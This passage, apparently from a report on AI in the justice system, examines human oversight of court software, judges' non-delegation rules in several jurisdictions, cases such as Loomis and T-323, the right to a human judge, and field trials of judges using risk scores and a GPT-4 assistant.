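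- **Involved interaction.** The program makes several real queries, possibly with no fixed limit, and continues its work after each answer. It might first ask whether the judge accepts a receipt as genuine. If she does, it recalculates the debt and asks whether a late-payment penalty is fair. If she does not, it asks whether she wants to hear the debtor.

A judge who answers a long questionnaire is not necessarily deeply involved. Twenty fixed yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to a single choice among 2^20 (about a million) options. People find the questions far easier to answer than that single choice, but the judge's answers never change what the program asks next.

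An arrangement can also formally belong to one class but operate as another. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the banks in SCHUFA appeared to make a final choice but reverted to trivial monitoring by following the score. The same is true of a judge who detains every defendant with a score of eight or more, because anyone could work out her decision from the score.

The word "trivial" understates the power to stop a program in court. If a judge blocks a wrong judgment and sends the claim to an ordinary hearing, the debtor may win there. Chiodo and colleagues themselves call stopping the machine a crucial safety role. The word fits only in that the judge cannot shape the program's answer.

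Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the human more influence and breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. A record of the questions and answers would show that the program recalculated the debt after the judge accepted the receipt. But this makes it harder to assign responsibility, because each answer affects later questions and each question affects how the judge sees the case. With endpoint action, it is clear who made the final choice but much less clear how the program produced the options. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable.

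The claimed trade-off is overstated for some court tools. If the small-claims program always gives the same output for the same input, an investigator can change one recorded answer, keep the others and run the program again. This would often show which answer caused the error. The trade-off is more convincing for a long conversation with a language model, where one changed reply can alter everything that follows.

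Courts also assign formal responsibility according to the office a person holds. Under the CEPEJ's guidelines, judges alone are responsible for their decisions, whatever technology they use. This holds even when a judge's interaction with the tool is complicated, though it is then harder to determine whether the judge, the vendor or the court administration was at fault.

More interaction also gives the program more opportunities to influence the judge. If it displays six questions about the receipt and none about whether the contract was fair, she may never consider fairness. To control the outcome, a judge has to be able to raise issues that the program's questions don't cover.

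### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person shields the system, and often the company behind it, from much of the blame.

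Chiodo and colleagues discuss a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber test car. The software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly misclassified her. It first warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly human reaction time. Criminal and civil liability fell on the operator, despite allegations that the technology was flawed and that Uber had a poor safety culture.

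The operator was partly at fault, having looked away from the road for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone. But the car had driven itself for 19 minutes while the operator had nothing to do, and people are bad at staying alert in such conditions. The company was therefore also at fault for relying on the operator's constant attention.

A judge usually has more time and more authority than the operator had. If she signs a draft that cites a case that does not exist, it is fair to blame her, because she could easily have checked. It would be much less fair to blame her for relying on a score that overstates the risk for young defendants if the vendor kept the formula secret and nobody gave her data from other cases. She could have rejected the score, but that power would have helped only if she had a reason to doubt it.

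The CEPEJ's rule that judges are exclusively responsible could therefore turn them into a crumple zone. The rule rightly aims to stop judges from blaming the software for their own decisions. But a judge can be responsible for a judgment without being solely to blame for every fault behind it. The CEPEJ partly recognises this by recommending that the state remain liable for damage from generative AI in the justice system.

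Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos can cause. Some workers had breathed in asbestos at several companies, and doctors could not establish which exposure had caused the disease. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, and in 2006 the House of Lords divided the damages according to how much each employer had added to the risk. Parliament then allowed victims to recover the full amount from one employer, which could seek contributions from the others.

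In a wrongful detention case, this could make a vendor pay for hiding a known weakness in its score and a ministry pay for giving judges five minutes per file. The comparison with asbestos is imperfect because hours of exposure are easier to measure than a program's influence on a judge. Many legal systems also protect judges from personal claims for damages, so they are more likely to face discipline or public blame. A disciplinary body could still apply the same idea by finding out who chose the tool, what the judge knew about it and how much time she had, before it decides how far she was at fault.

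## What court rules forbid judges to delegate

A judge is responsible for every judgment she signs, even though she may have little control over the software she uses. Courts' rules for their own judges mostly base this responsibility on a principle much older than software. The law gives the power to decide a case to a particular judge, and she may not hand it to anyone or anything else. The Canadian Judicial Council's version of this non-delegation rule applies to law clerks, administrative assistants and computer programs alike, "regardless of their capabilities", so a judge could not excuse herself by showing that the program decides better than she does.

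### Eight versions of the rule

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, part of an October 2025 report on AI in the courts of Victoria, Australia, compares rules from more than a dozen jurisdictions. Many of these rules ban delegation, but their wording varies a good deal.

| Jurisdiction | What judges may not do | What they may do | Term in the rule on decisions |
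|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Delegate decision-making authority to a clerk, an assistant or a program | Use support such as spell-checking, dictation and a colleague's advice | None |
| Brazil | Let an AI-assisted decision go without human supervision | Use AI as support, while staying responsible for the final decision | "Human supervision", a synonym for oversight |
| Colombia | Let AI replace human rationality or decision-making | Use AI if they disclose whether, how and which tools they used | None, though a 2024 ruling lists "human control" among its principles |
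| Hong Kong | Let generative AI take over judicial functions | Summarise, translate and do administrative work; research the law with extra caution | None; judges must decide "independently and personally" |
| Kerala (India) | Use AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment | Use approved tools for assistance only | None |
| England and Wales (April 2025) | The guidance advises against AI for legal research and legal analysis | Summarise texts, write presentations and do administrative work | None; judges are "personally responsible" |
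| South Carolina | Draft orders or opinions with generative AI without human oversight and approval | Draft them with such oversight and approval | "Direct human oversight" |
| New South Wales | Use generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse evidence or edit judgments | Do secondary legal research, if they verify the results | None |

None of these rules on decisions uses the phrase "human involvement", although most of them require it in substance. Brazil and South Carolina use the language of oversight, but they apply it to each decision or document, which is closer to involvement than to the system-wide monitoring in the AI Act. South Carolina's wording also does not specify whose oversight counts. A clerk's could satisfy it, so the judge's duty to approve the draft herself has to come from her judicial office.

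Responsibility and non-delegation are different duties, though the rules often put them side by side. In Illinois, judges "remain ultimately responsible" for their decisions. That wording makes a judge responsible for a draft she signs unread, but it does not forbid her to sign it. Hong Kong's rule forbids it because she has not made the decision personally. The English guidance, which the judiciary revised in October 2025, puts more weight on responsibility than on non-delegation, and the position statement of October 2026 adds that AI may only support judicial decision-making.

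### Banning an activity or requiring approval

The strictest rules name activities that judges must do without AI. In November 2024, the Chief Justice of New South Wales signed the Supreme Court's *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges in Respect of Use of Generative AI*, which apply to all courts in the state. They bar judges from using generative AI to write reasons for judgment or to analyse evidence in preparation for them. Judges should not even use it to proofread, and they should not enter any part of a draft judgment into such a program. The guidelines still appear in UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation*, a March 2026 list of Australian court rules.

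South Carolina, by contrast, lets a judge use AI to draft an opinion as long as someone oversees and approves the result.

Suppose one judge decides a small claim, dictates her reasons to a chatbot and checks every line of the text it returns. Another lets the chatbot decide the claim from the file, then skims the draft and signs it. Both break the rule in New South Wales. In South Carolina, the first judge complies, and the second can at least argue that she approved the draft. The New South Wales activity ban prohibits a harmless use along with a harmful one, while South Carolina's approval rule may allow both.

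Banning an activity is much easier to enforce than requiring oversight. A log that shows a draft judgment in a chatbot proves a breach, whereas it is hard to prove that a judge did not really oversee a text. But the ban also covers minor edits. A judge in Sydney may not use AI to check the punctuation in her judgments, even though Australia's Chief Justice, Stephen Gageler, announced a High Court pilot of closed AI programs for editing judgments in 2025.

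The New South Wales guidelines also have a gap because they cover only generative AI, which they define as AI that creates new content. Software that calculates a defendant's risk score arguably falls outside them, although the score could influence the outcome far more than a spell-checker could.

Kerala avoids this gap by covering all AI tools and banning their use to arrive at a finding or judgment, whatever the technique. But the word "arrive" is ambiguous. If a judge reads an AI summary of the evidence and then makes the finding it suggests, it is unclear whether she used AI to arrive at the finding or only to prepare for it.

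The Victorian Law Reform Commission had the same difficulty separating support from decision-making. It classed chronologies, summaries, grammar correction and help with complex research on a single issue as permitted, and predictive analytics and AI "assistants" that check and comment on drafts as forbidden. The European Commission, by contrast, would exempt a tool from the AI Act's high-risk duties if the tool only lists facts that a finished draft does not address.

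The Victorian ordering of these two uses seems the wrong way round. A judge reads a summary before she has formed a view, but by the time she reads a comment on her draft, she has already chosen an outcome and reasons. The comment may still change her mind, but she can compare it with her own position.

The commission decided not to list approved and forbidden uses in the judges' guidelines because new products would soon make the list outdated. Judges therefore have to apply the distinction case by case. Ian Freckelton, an Australian barrister and professor whom the commission consulted, thought it unrealistic to expect judges not to use AI, and wanted the rules to focus on whether the judge's mind has engaged with every relevant part of the judgment.

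### Whether the parties find out

A party can complain about delegation only if she has reason to suspect it. Colombia requires judges and court staff to disclose which AI tools they used in a decision and how they used them. California tells judges to consider disclosure when they use generative AI for content they provide to the public. New Zealand tells judges they need not disclose their use of a chatbot, and England and Wales does not generally oblige judges to describe their preparatory work.

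The Federal Court of Canada has promised not to use AI in making its judgments without first consulting the public. The Victorian Law Reform Commission counts this as a disclosure rule, but it works differently from Colombia's because the consultation happens only once, before the court adopts a tool. A party whose case comes up three years later would not learn from it how the judge used the tool.

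The May 2025 version of UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* gives judges the most specific instructions on disclosing AI use. A judge who uses generative AI to draft a ruling should put the generated text in quotation marks and cite it as she would a book. UNESCO also wants judges to verify outputs, take responsibility for them, keep confidential data out of external tools and let the parties contest decisions made with AI support.

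Quotation marks work well for a chatbot's answer that a judge copies into the ruling. If she instead rewrites an AI draft sentence by sentence, they are of little use, because even she can no longer tell where the quotation ends. A short statement that she began from an AI draft would be more informative for the parties.

Judges in Victoria's Supreme Court opposed disclosure of supportive uses of AI. They told the commission that the court's reasons stand on their own and that an appeal can correct any error. This argument is sound for errors of law, which a higher court can find in the reasons whoever wrote them, but weak for delegation, because a fluent AI draft can discuss evidence that the judge never looked at. A New York City Bar Association working group listed help for appeal courts among the benefits of disclosure.

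As a compromise, the commission decided that individual judges would not have to disclose supportive uses, but the courts would publish an inventory of the tools they make available.

### What Loomis requires of a sentencing judge

The best-known ruling on how much a judge may rely on a program is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS charts that rated his risk of reoffending as high on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent).

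The sentencing judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of extended supervision.

Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process in three ways. He could not check its accuracy because the company kept the formula secret. The score described a group of people like him, but he had a right to be sentenced for what he himself had done. It also took his sex into account.

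The court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, although he could not see how the program weighed them. Using group data would have been a problem if the score had determined the sentence, but the judge had other reasons for it. The court accepted that including sex made the score more accurate because men and women reoffend at different rates. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex as a separate factor.

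The judgment nonetheless limits how a Wisconsin judge may use the score. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. She may use it to divert a low-risk offender from prison, to help assess whether supervision would work, and to set the conditions of supervision. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn in writing that the formula is secret, that the score relies on group data, that no validation study exists for Wisconsin, that there are doubts about the scores of minority offenders, and that the developers did not design the tool for sentencing.

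The judge must explain the factors other than the score that independently support the sentence. In Loomis's case, the judge said at a later hearing that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings and would have passed the same sentence without it. The Supreme Court accepted this.

That test is weak because even an honest judge who has seen a high score cannot know what she would have done without it, and almost every criminal file contains enough bad facts to support a severe sentence on paper. The permitted and forbidden uses are also hard to separate. If judges may use a low score to keep an offender out of prison, offenders without one are more likely to go there, so the score helps decide who is imprisoned.

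Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. She wanted sentencing judges to put the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would demand more of judges than listing other factors, since they would have to learn something about the program before citing it.

Satterthwaite goes further than either opinion. She recommends that states never use predictive analytics as a basis for prosecution or detention, which would rule out using a score even as one of several reasons to detain someone.

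### What Colombia's T-323 requires

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT in ruling T-323 of August 2024. The mother of an autistic child wanted the family's health insurer to waive charges for his therapies and cover his transport. Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, found for the child on appeal in January 2023 and included in his judgment four questions he had put to ChatGPT, with its answers. One was whether an autistic minor is exempt from paying fees for therapy. Another was whether courts should grant claims of this kind, which was close to the question he had to decide. He said he wanted to save time in drafting, not to replace the judge's decision.

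The Constitutional Court considered whether this had violated due process, including the right to a "natural judge", meaning the judge the law assigns to the case. It found no violation. Padilla had made his decision and given reasons for it before he used ChatGPT, so the program had not taken over his function.

The ruling also sets out principles for later cases, including transparency, responsibility, privacy, verification, human control and a ban on replacing human rationality with AI. The court ordered the council that administers Colombia's judiciary to issue guidance, and the council did so in December 2024.

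A Colombian judge who uses a chatbot therefore has to show that the decision is her own, that she has been open about using the tool and that she has checked its output. Unlike the Wisconsin court, the Constitutional Court attached great importance to whether the judge had decided before consulting the tool. A Wisconsin judge may read the score first, as long as she can give enough other reasons afterwards. T-323 leaves some doubt about whether a Colombian judgment would stand if the judge asked ChatGPT whether to grant a claim before making up her mind, because Padilla's judgment survived on the basis that he had already decided.

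The Constitutional Court had the evidence in Padilla's case because he had printed the conversation. A less candid judge would have left no record, and without one, a rule that depends on when the judge made up her mind is nearly impossible to apply. A short, dated note of her provisional view, written before she opens the tool, would help. The EDPS similarly suggests that operators record their own view first. The note would also give a Wisconsin judge better evidence than a statement made years later about what she would have done.

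### Is there a right to a human judge?

The non-delegation rule binds judges, and a legislature could change it. If parliament assigned all claims under €500 to a program by law, no judge would be delegating anything. A right to a human judge would belong to the parties, who could use it to challenge such a law.

Satterthwaite argues that this right already exists. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and she thinks such a tribunal requires access to a human judge. The UN Human Rights Committee treats the guarantee as absolute, so if she is right, there can be no exception for small claims. She also opposes such an exception because a small sum can matter greatly to the person owed it. As an independent expert, she can recommend that states uphold the right but cannot bind them.

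No treaty expressly requires a judge to be human. Article 14 does not use the word "human" to describe the tribunal, and neither does Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, a 2026 article on the right to be judged by a human, concedes this about Article 6 but replies that the drafters of 1950 took human judges for granted. They did, but they also took paper files for granted, so the assumption alone does not establish a right. Establishing one requires showing that a fair trial needs a human for some purpose.

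Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, tries to identify that purpose and relies on fairness. The European Court of Human Rights requires a tribunal to examine submissions and evidence properly, so that the parties are truly "heard". Górski argues that AI cannot do this in complicated cases, because it cannot weigh an unpredictable body of evidence or sense what a society currently accepts as fair. He makes an exception for orders to pay undisputed invoices. He doubts that the purpose is independence, which only requires freedom from undue influence. Programmers and training data shape an AI judge, but human judges are also shaped by education, prejudice and legal databases. Farooqui credits him with the opposite view on independence.

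This argument depends on what AI can do, and Górski explicitly limited it to AI as it stood in 2023. Models have since become much better at handling long and varied evidence, so there are fewer cases in which a program could not examine the file properly. If poor performance is the only objection to an AI judge, the right to a human judge will end once AI performs well enough.

An argument from dignity avoids this weakness. In their chapter *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley and Mimi Zou read Article 6 in the light of human dignity, which includes protection from dehumanisation. On this view, a defendant is wronged when nobody listens to him, even if the sentence is correct. Pakistan's Supreme Court made a similar point in a 2025 judgment, quoted by Satterthwaite, that tied the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened".

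But in a May 2025 speech (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), the Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, suggested that injured claimants might prefer to have an AI set their damages on established principles rather than wait two years for a similar result from a judge, especially if they could appeal to a human. He also asked what rights people should have "in addition to" Article 6, which suggests that he did not regard the matter as settled.

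It is hard to see how a claimant loses her dignity by freely choosing a faster decision from a program. Farooqui would forbid that choice in state courts, comparing it to a defendant agreeing to trial by coin flip, but would allow it with safeguards in private arbitration. The comparison is weak because a competent program, unlike a coin, takes the evidence into account. The better reason for caution is that the choice may not be free. A claimant who cannot pay her rent during a two-year wait for a judge will take the faster decision whatever she thinks of it.

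Farooqui defines the right as requiring that humans either make final decisions or "superintend" them. A judge who superintends a program from a control screen decides nothing, so the second option would reduce the right to a form of oversight. Farooqui rejects rubber-stamping elsewhere in the article, but he accepts that human review will become largely symbolic once AI reasons as well as people do.

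The European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on an AI judge. When it does, the requirement that a tribunal truly hear the parties will be a sufficient basis for a decision, at least in contested cases. The requirement is harder to apply to undisputed debts, because the parties often have no arguments for a tribunal to hear.

### Accountability and oversight in Victoria

The Victorian Law Reform Commission separates non-delegation from oversight. Its *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* sets out eight principles, including one on accountability and independence and another on human oversight and monitoring. The other six cover fairness, openness, the right to challenge a decision, privacy, access to justice and efficiency.

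Under the principle of accountability and independence, AI must not compromise a person's right to an independent court, and everyone who uses AI remains responsible for their own work. Human oversight and monitoring is a task for courts and tribunals as institutions. They must test a system before they use it and keep assessing it afterwards, and the amount of oversight depends on the use and its risks. A judge's responsibility for her decision, however, is the same in every case, from a €50 claim to a murder sentence.

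The separation is not perfect, because the principle on contestability also calls for human oversight of decisions that AI has "made or materially influenced". Since the commission wants to prohibit AI from making judicial decisions, "made" can only refer to administrative decisions, such as the automatic listing of cases.

The commission proposed a rule for judicial decisions under which judges must not delegate their authority to AI and must "turn their minds" to the evidence and submissions. The phrase comes from Australian case law on the duty to give reasons. In *DPP v Harika*, a Victorian judge explained that having to state reasons makes judicial officers turn their minds to the issues, and that others can check the reasons to see whether they did. The commission also cites *Cesan*, in which the High Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had slept through parts of the first.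 Chief Justice Robert French wrote that a court that appears not to attend to the evidence and arguments appears not to be following the judicial process. That reasoning also applies to a judge who leaves the reading to an AI program, because she has not attended to the evidence either.

The Supreme Court of Victoria issued guidelines for its judges on 14 May 2026, three months after the government tabled the commission's report. The guidelines are barely a page long and do not contain the word "human". They bar judges from using generative AI for judicial decision-making. Judges may use AI to organise case materials, produce summaries and chronologies, proofread, and help with legal research, but these uses are not a substitute for reading or listening to the evidence. For work on cases, judges may use only tools that the court has approved.

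The commission recommended a ban on AI in judicial decision-making. The court narrowed this in its guidelines, which ban only generative AI even though they define AI more broadly. A risk score would therefore fall outside the express ban, as it does in New South Wales. The court could still refuse to approve the tool, and the guidelines describe judges as exercising their own judgment, so the gap is probably narrower in practice than the wording suggests.

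On the same day, the court published a practice note for lawyers, litigants and witnesses. Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users* (2026) reports that these court users must verify AI content with "meaningful human control". The phrase began as a demand about autonomous weapons, but here it means checking a submission for errors. The court evidently saw no need for the phrase in its rules for judges. Victoria's County Court followed with a similar pair of documents, according to Hall & Wilcox.

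In 2024 the Supreme Court said it did not use AI for decisions because AI "does not engage in a reasoning process". It later told the commission that its statement on AI use might need revisiting as the technology developed. The 2026 guidelines also dropped this justification and instead say that judges consider each matter, exercise their judgment and, where appropriate, give reasons. They make no claim about what AI can do, so, like the Canadian rule, they would still apply if a program could reason better than any judge.

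Rules of this kind treat the judge as the author of the decision. She need not write the text herself, and judges in many countries have long signed their clerks' drafts. But she must reach the outcome herself from the evidence and arguments, and the written reasons must be the ones she would give if asked. A judge who signs a program's draft without reading it breaks the rule, however well the court tests and monitors the program.

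## What judges do with machine advice

A rule that a judge must decide for herself works only if she can still do so after a program has advised her. Researchers have studied whether judges can do this mostly with risk scores in American criminal courts, where they can count outcomes such as missed hearings and new arrests after a defendant is released. Only a few studies cover judges who use language models.

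### Three questions about a tool

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on risk scores and separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and what changes when judges see its advice. A tool that does well on one question may do badly on the next, because even very accurate advice has no effect if judges ignore it.

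The tools predict moderately well. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For six pretrial tools, the published values range from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools rank roughly three in ten of these pairs in the wrong order.

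Comparisons of algorithms with judges give mixed results. In a 2018 simulation, a machine-learning algorithm could have cut pretrial crime, mostly missed hearings, by up to 24.7 per cent. The judges in that study released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. But most tools that courts use are simpler than this one. These comparisons are also limited because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

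On the third question, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Their best evidence is a field trial in Wisconsin.

### The Wisconsin trial

Between 2017 and 2019, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received risk scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some bail hearings but not in others. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. It rates the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing and the risk that he will commit a new crime, each from one to six, and flags a risk of violence. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

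Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the score. This made the allocation practically random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first paper on the trial. Judges could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, and they had other information about the defendant.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. The counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) show that judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of the 948 cases where they saw it and 69.9 per cent of the 943 cases where they did not. The 70 per cent figure therefore fits the judges who did not see the recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points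 (standard error 2.0), or about one case in 18.

To find out whether the advice improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. A judge errs if she grants a signature bond to someone who then offends, or if she imposes cash bail on someone who would not have offended without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomisation gets round the problem. Let *a* be the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and offend, *b* the share who get one and do not offend, and *q* the unknown share who would not offend if they all got one. The share of defendants whom judges wrongly put on cash bail is then *q* − *b*, so the total error rate is

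*a* + *q* − *b*.

Because assignment to the groups was random, *q* should be the same in both. It cancels out when researchers subtract one error rate from the other, leaving only quantities they can observe.

The trial found that showing judges the tool's recommendations made no significant difference to their error rates, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new crime or a new violent crime. The tool on its own tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended. Judges did use the recommendations a little. When the tool recommended cash bail, they imposed it in 52 per cent of cases if they saw the recommendation and in 43 per cent if they did not. But they imposed cash bail less often when they saw a recommendation for a signature bond, so the overall share of defendants on cash bail stayed at about a quarter.

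The result comes from interim data in one county and does not rule out a small improvement. Judges who see scores in some cases may also apply what they learn from them to cases without scores, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how biases in how judges respond to scores can shift the estimated effect.

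### A second trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial of the PSA with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judges made their first bail decision without a hearing. They had the charges, a police officer's short sworn account of the arrest, any criminal record they chose to look up and, in about half the cases, the PSA.

The Wisconsin judges started out mostly more lenient than the tool, and the Utah judges started out far harsher. The figures below are shares of all cases in each group.

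| | Wisconsin, advice hidden | Wisconsin, advice shown | Utah, advice hidden | Utah, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agree | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge more lenient than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

Despite this difference, the advice raised agreement by about six points in both places. In Utah, nearly all of the change came from judges releasing more of the people the tool recommended for release.

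Whether the Utah judges made better decisions with the PSA depends on how one values the outcomes. Imai and colleagues assign negative values to cash bail and to new crimes, and add a penalty for regret, such as when a judge imposes bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The more cash bail counts against a decision, the better the decisions with the PSA look. Someone who cares mostly about preventing crime may reach a different conclusion from the same data.

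The Utah figures are also relevant to the SCHUFA test, under which a score can itself be an automated decision if the decision-maker "draws strongly" on it. When the PSA advised against release, judges who saw the advice refused release in 84 per cent of cases, and judges who had not seen it refused in 85 per cent. The harsh recommendations apparently had no effect on the judges, so the high rate of agreement does not prove that they drew strongly on the tool.

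### When judges override the score

Virginia's courts began to use risk scores in the early 2000s to divert low-risk, non-violent felony offenders from prison or jail, but judges kept the final say. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below and just above the cut-off for a diversion recommendation, who were otherwise nearly identical. Those just below it, who qualified for diversion, were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

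The advice influenced judges, but they still diverted fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration did not fall, because longer sentences for high-risk offenders offset shorter ones for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell either. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, perhaps because they did not find them useful.

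A second study of Virginia seems to contradict this. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes an analysis of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions, in which the tool's recommendations led to markedly less jail time. The two findings are compatible if the second concerns offenders whom the tool rated low-risk, since Stevenson and Doleac also found shorter sentences for them. Both studies raise concerns about race. In the courts that responded most to the tool, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants with high scores than with Black defendants with the same scores. Selective adherence would be expected to produce this pattern, though it could have other causes.

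Virginia judges overrode the tool in many cases for reasons that had little to do with prediction. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, the probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. A statistician who counts only reoffending will record leniency towards a 19-year-old as a mistake, even though the judge may have accepted the prediction and still thought prison unjust.

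Bail is a better setting for judging overrides, because the law usually gives judges fewer aims to balance. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study covered only 62 judges, so this group is about six people, and the description of what they did differently is tentative. They were less likely than their colleagues to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct.

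These results weaken the case that the power to override is a safeguard in itself. Most of the judges used that power without improving on the algorithm. But a court that abolished overrides would lose the corrections made by the few judges who did improve on it, and it could identify those judges only by following up their cases.

### Following a score for cover

A judge may follow a recommendation that she doubts. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the tool's predictions stayed the same. The judges therefore had no new information about the defendant. Albright's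 explanation is that a recommendation lessens the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can share the blame for it.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect something similar in Virginia's sex offence cases. The state introduced a separate score for these cases to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, yet sentences fell on average. A low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient but feared bad publicity if the offender committed another crime.

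But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in a separate paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

These judges may have assessed the advice accurately and followed it to protect themselves, so this is not automation bias in the strict sense. Training them to be sceptical of software would probably change little. Removing the penalties for departing from a recommendation would help more. The CEPEJ tries to do this in its guidelines on generative AI by not requiring special reasons for a departure.

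### Judges with language models

The largest experiment with judges and generative AI took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and linked it to about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups: 1,197 got the assistant and training in how to use it, 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

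Training judges on the tool greatly increased their use of it. They sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges who had the tool but took only the general course. The specific training also led them to use it more for summarising and improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where a language model is more likely to invent an answer.

Judges used nearly 60 per cent of all prompts to ask for information about law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges asked the assistant to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input of their own. That would be around 40 prompts for the average trained judge. Some may have been requests for second opinions that the judge then rejected, and the chat logs do not show how many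 answers ended up in judgments. A court with a strict non-delegation rule would still have reason to look at those prompts.

Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In a district where about 20 per cent of judges had received the early training, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. That seems surprisingly large, because if the gain came only from the trained judges, each must have resolved over 30 per cent more cases while sending the assistant about five prompts a week. The estimate also compares whole districts over a single year. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, another 492 judges were due to receive the tool in September of that year, which makes the comparison less clear.

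The extra speed did not visibly harm quality. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1 per cent, although that result is statistically weak. A language model compared each judge's earlier and later judgments without being told which was which, and rated the later one better in 59 per cent of comparisons for trained judges and 42 per cent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other.

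These measures would miss some of the errors that matter most. A clear, well-organised judgment can overlook a payment that appears only in the case file, and a reader of the judgment alone cannot notice this. Litigants may decide not to appeal because they lack money, or because they do not know that a program contributed to the judgment. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence, but Mehmood and colleagues expect these to take several years.

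*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) measures errors directly, though with law students in place of judges. The Los Angeles study concerns default judgments, which a creditor can win when the debtor does not respond. The researchers first audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted such a judgment. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, 10 per cent awarded too much, and 32 per cent contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. Court attorneys check each case against over a dozen requirements in about four minutes.

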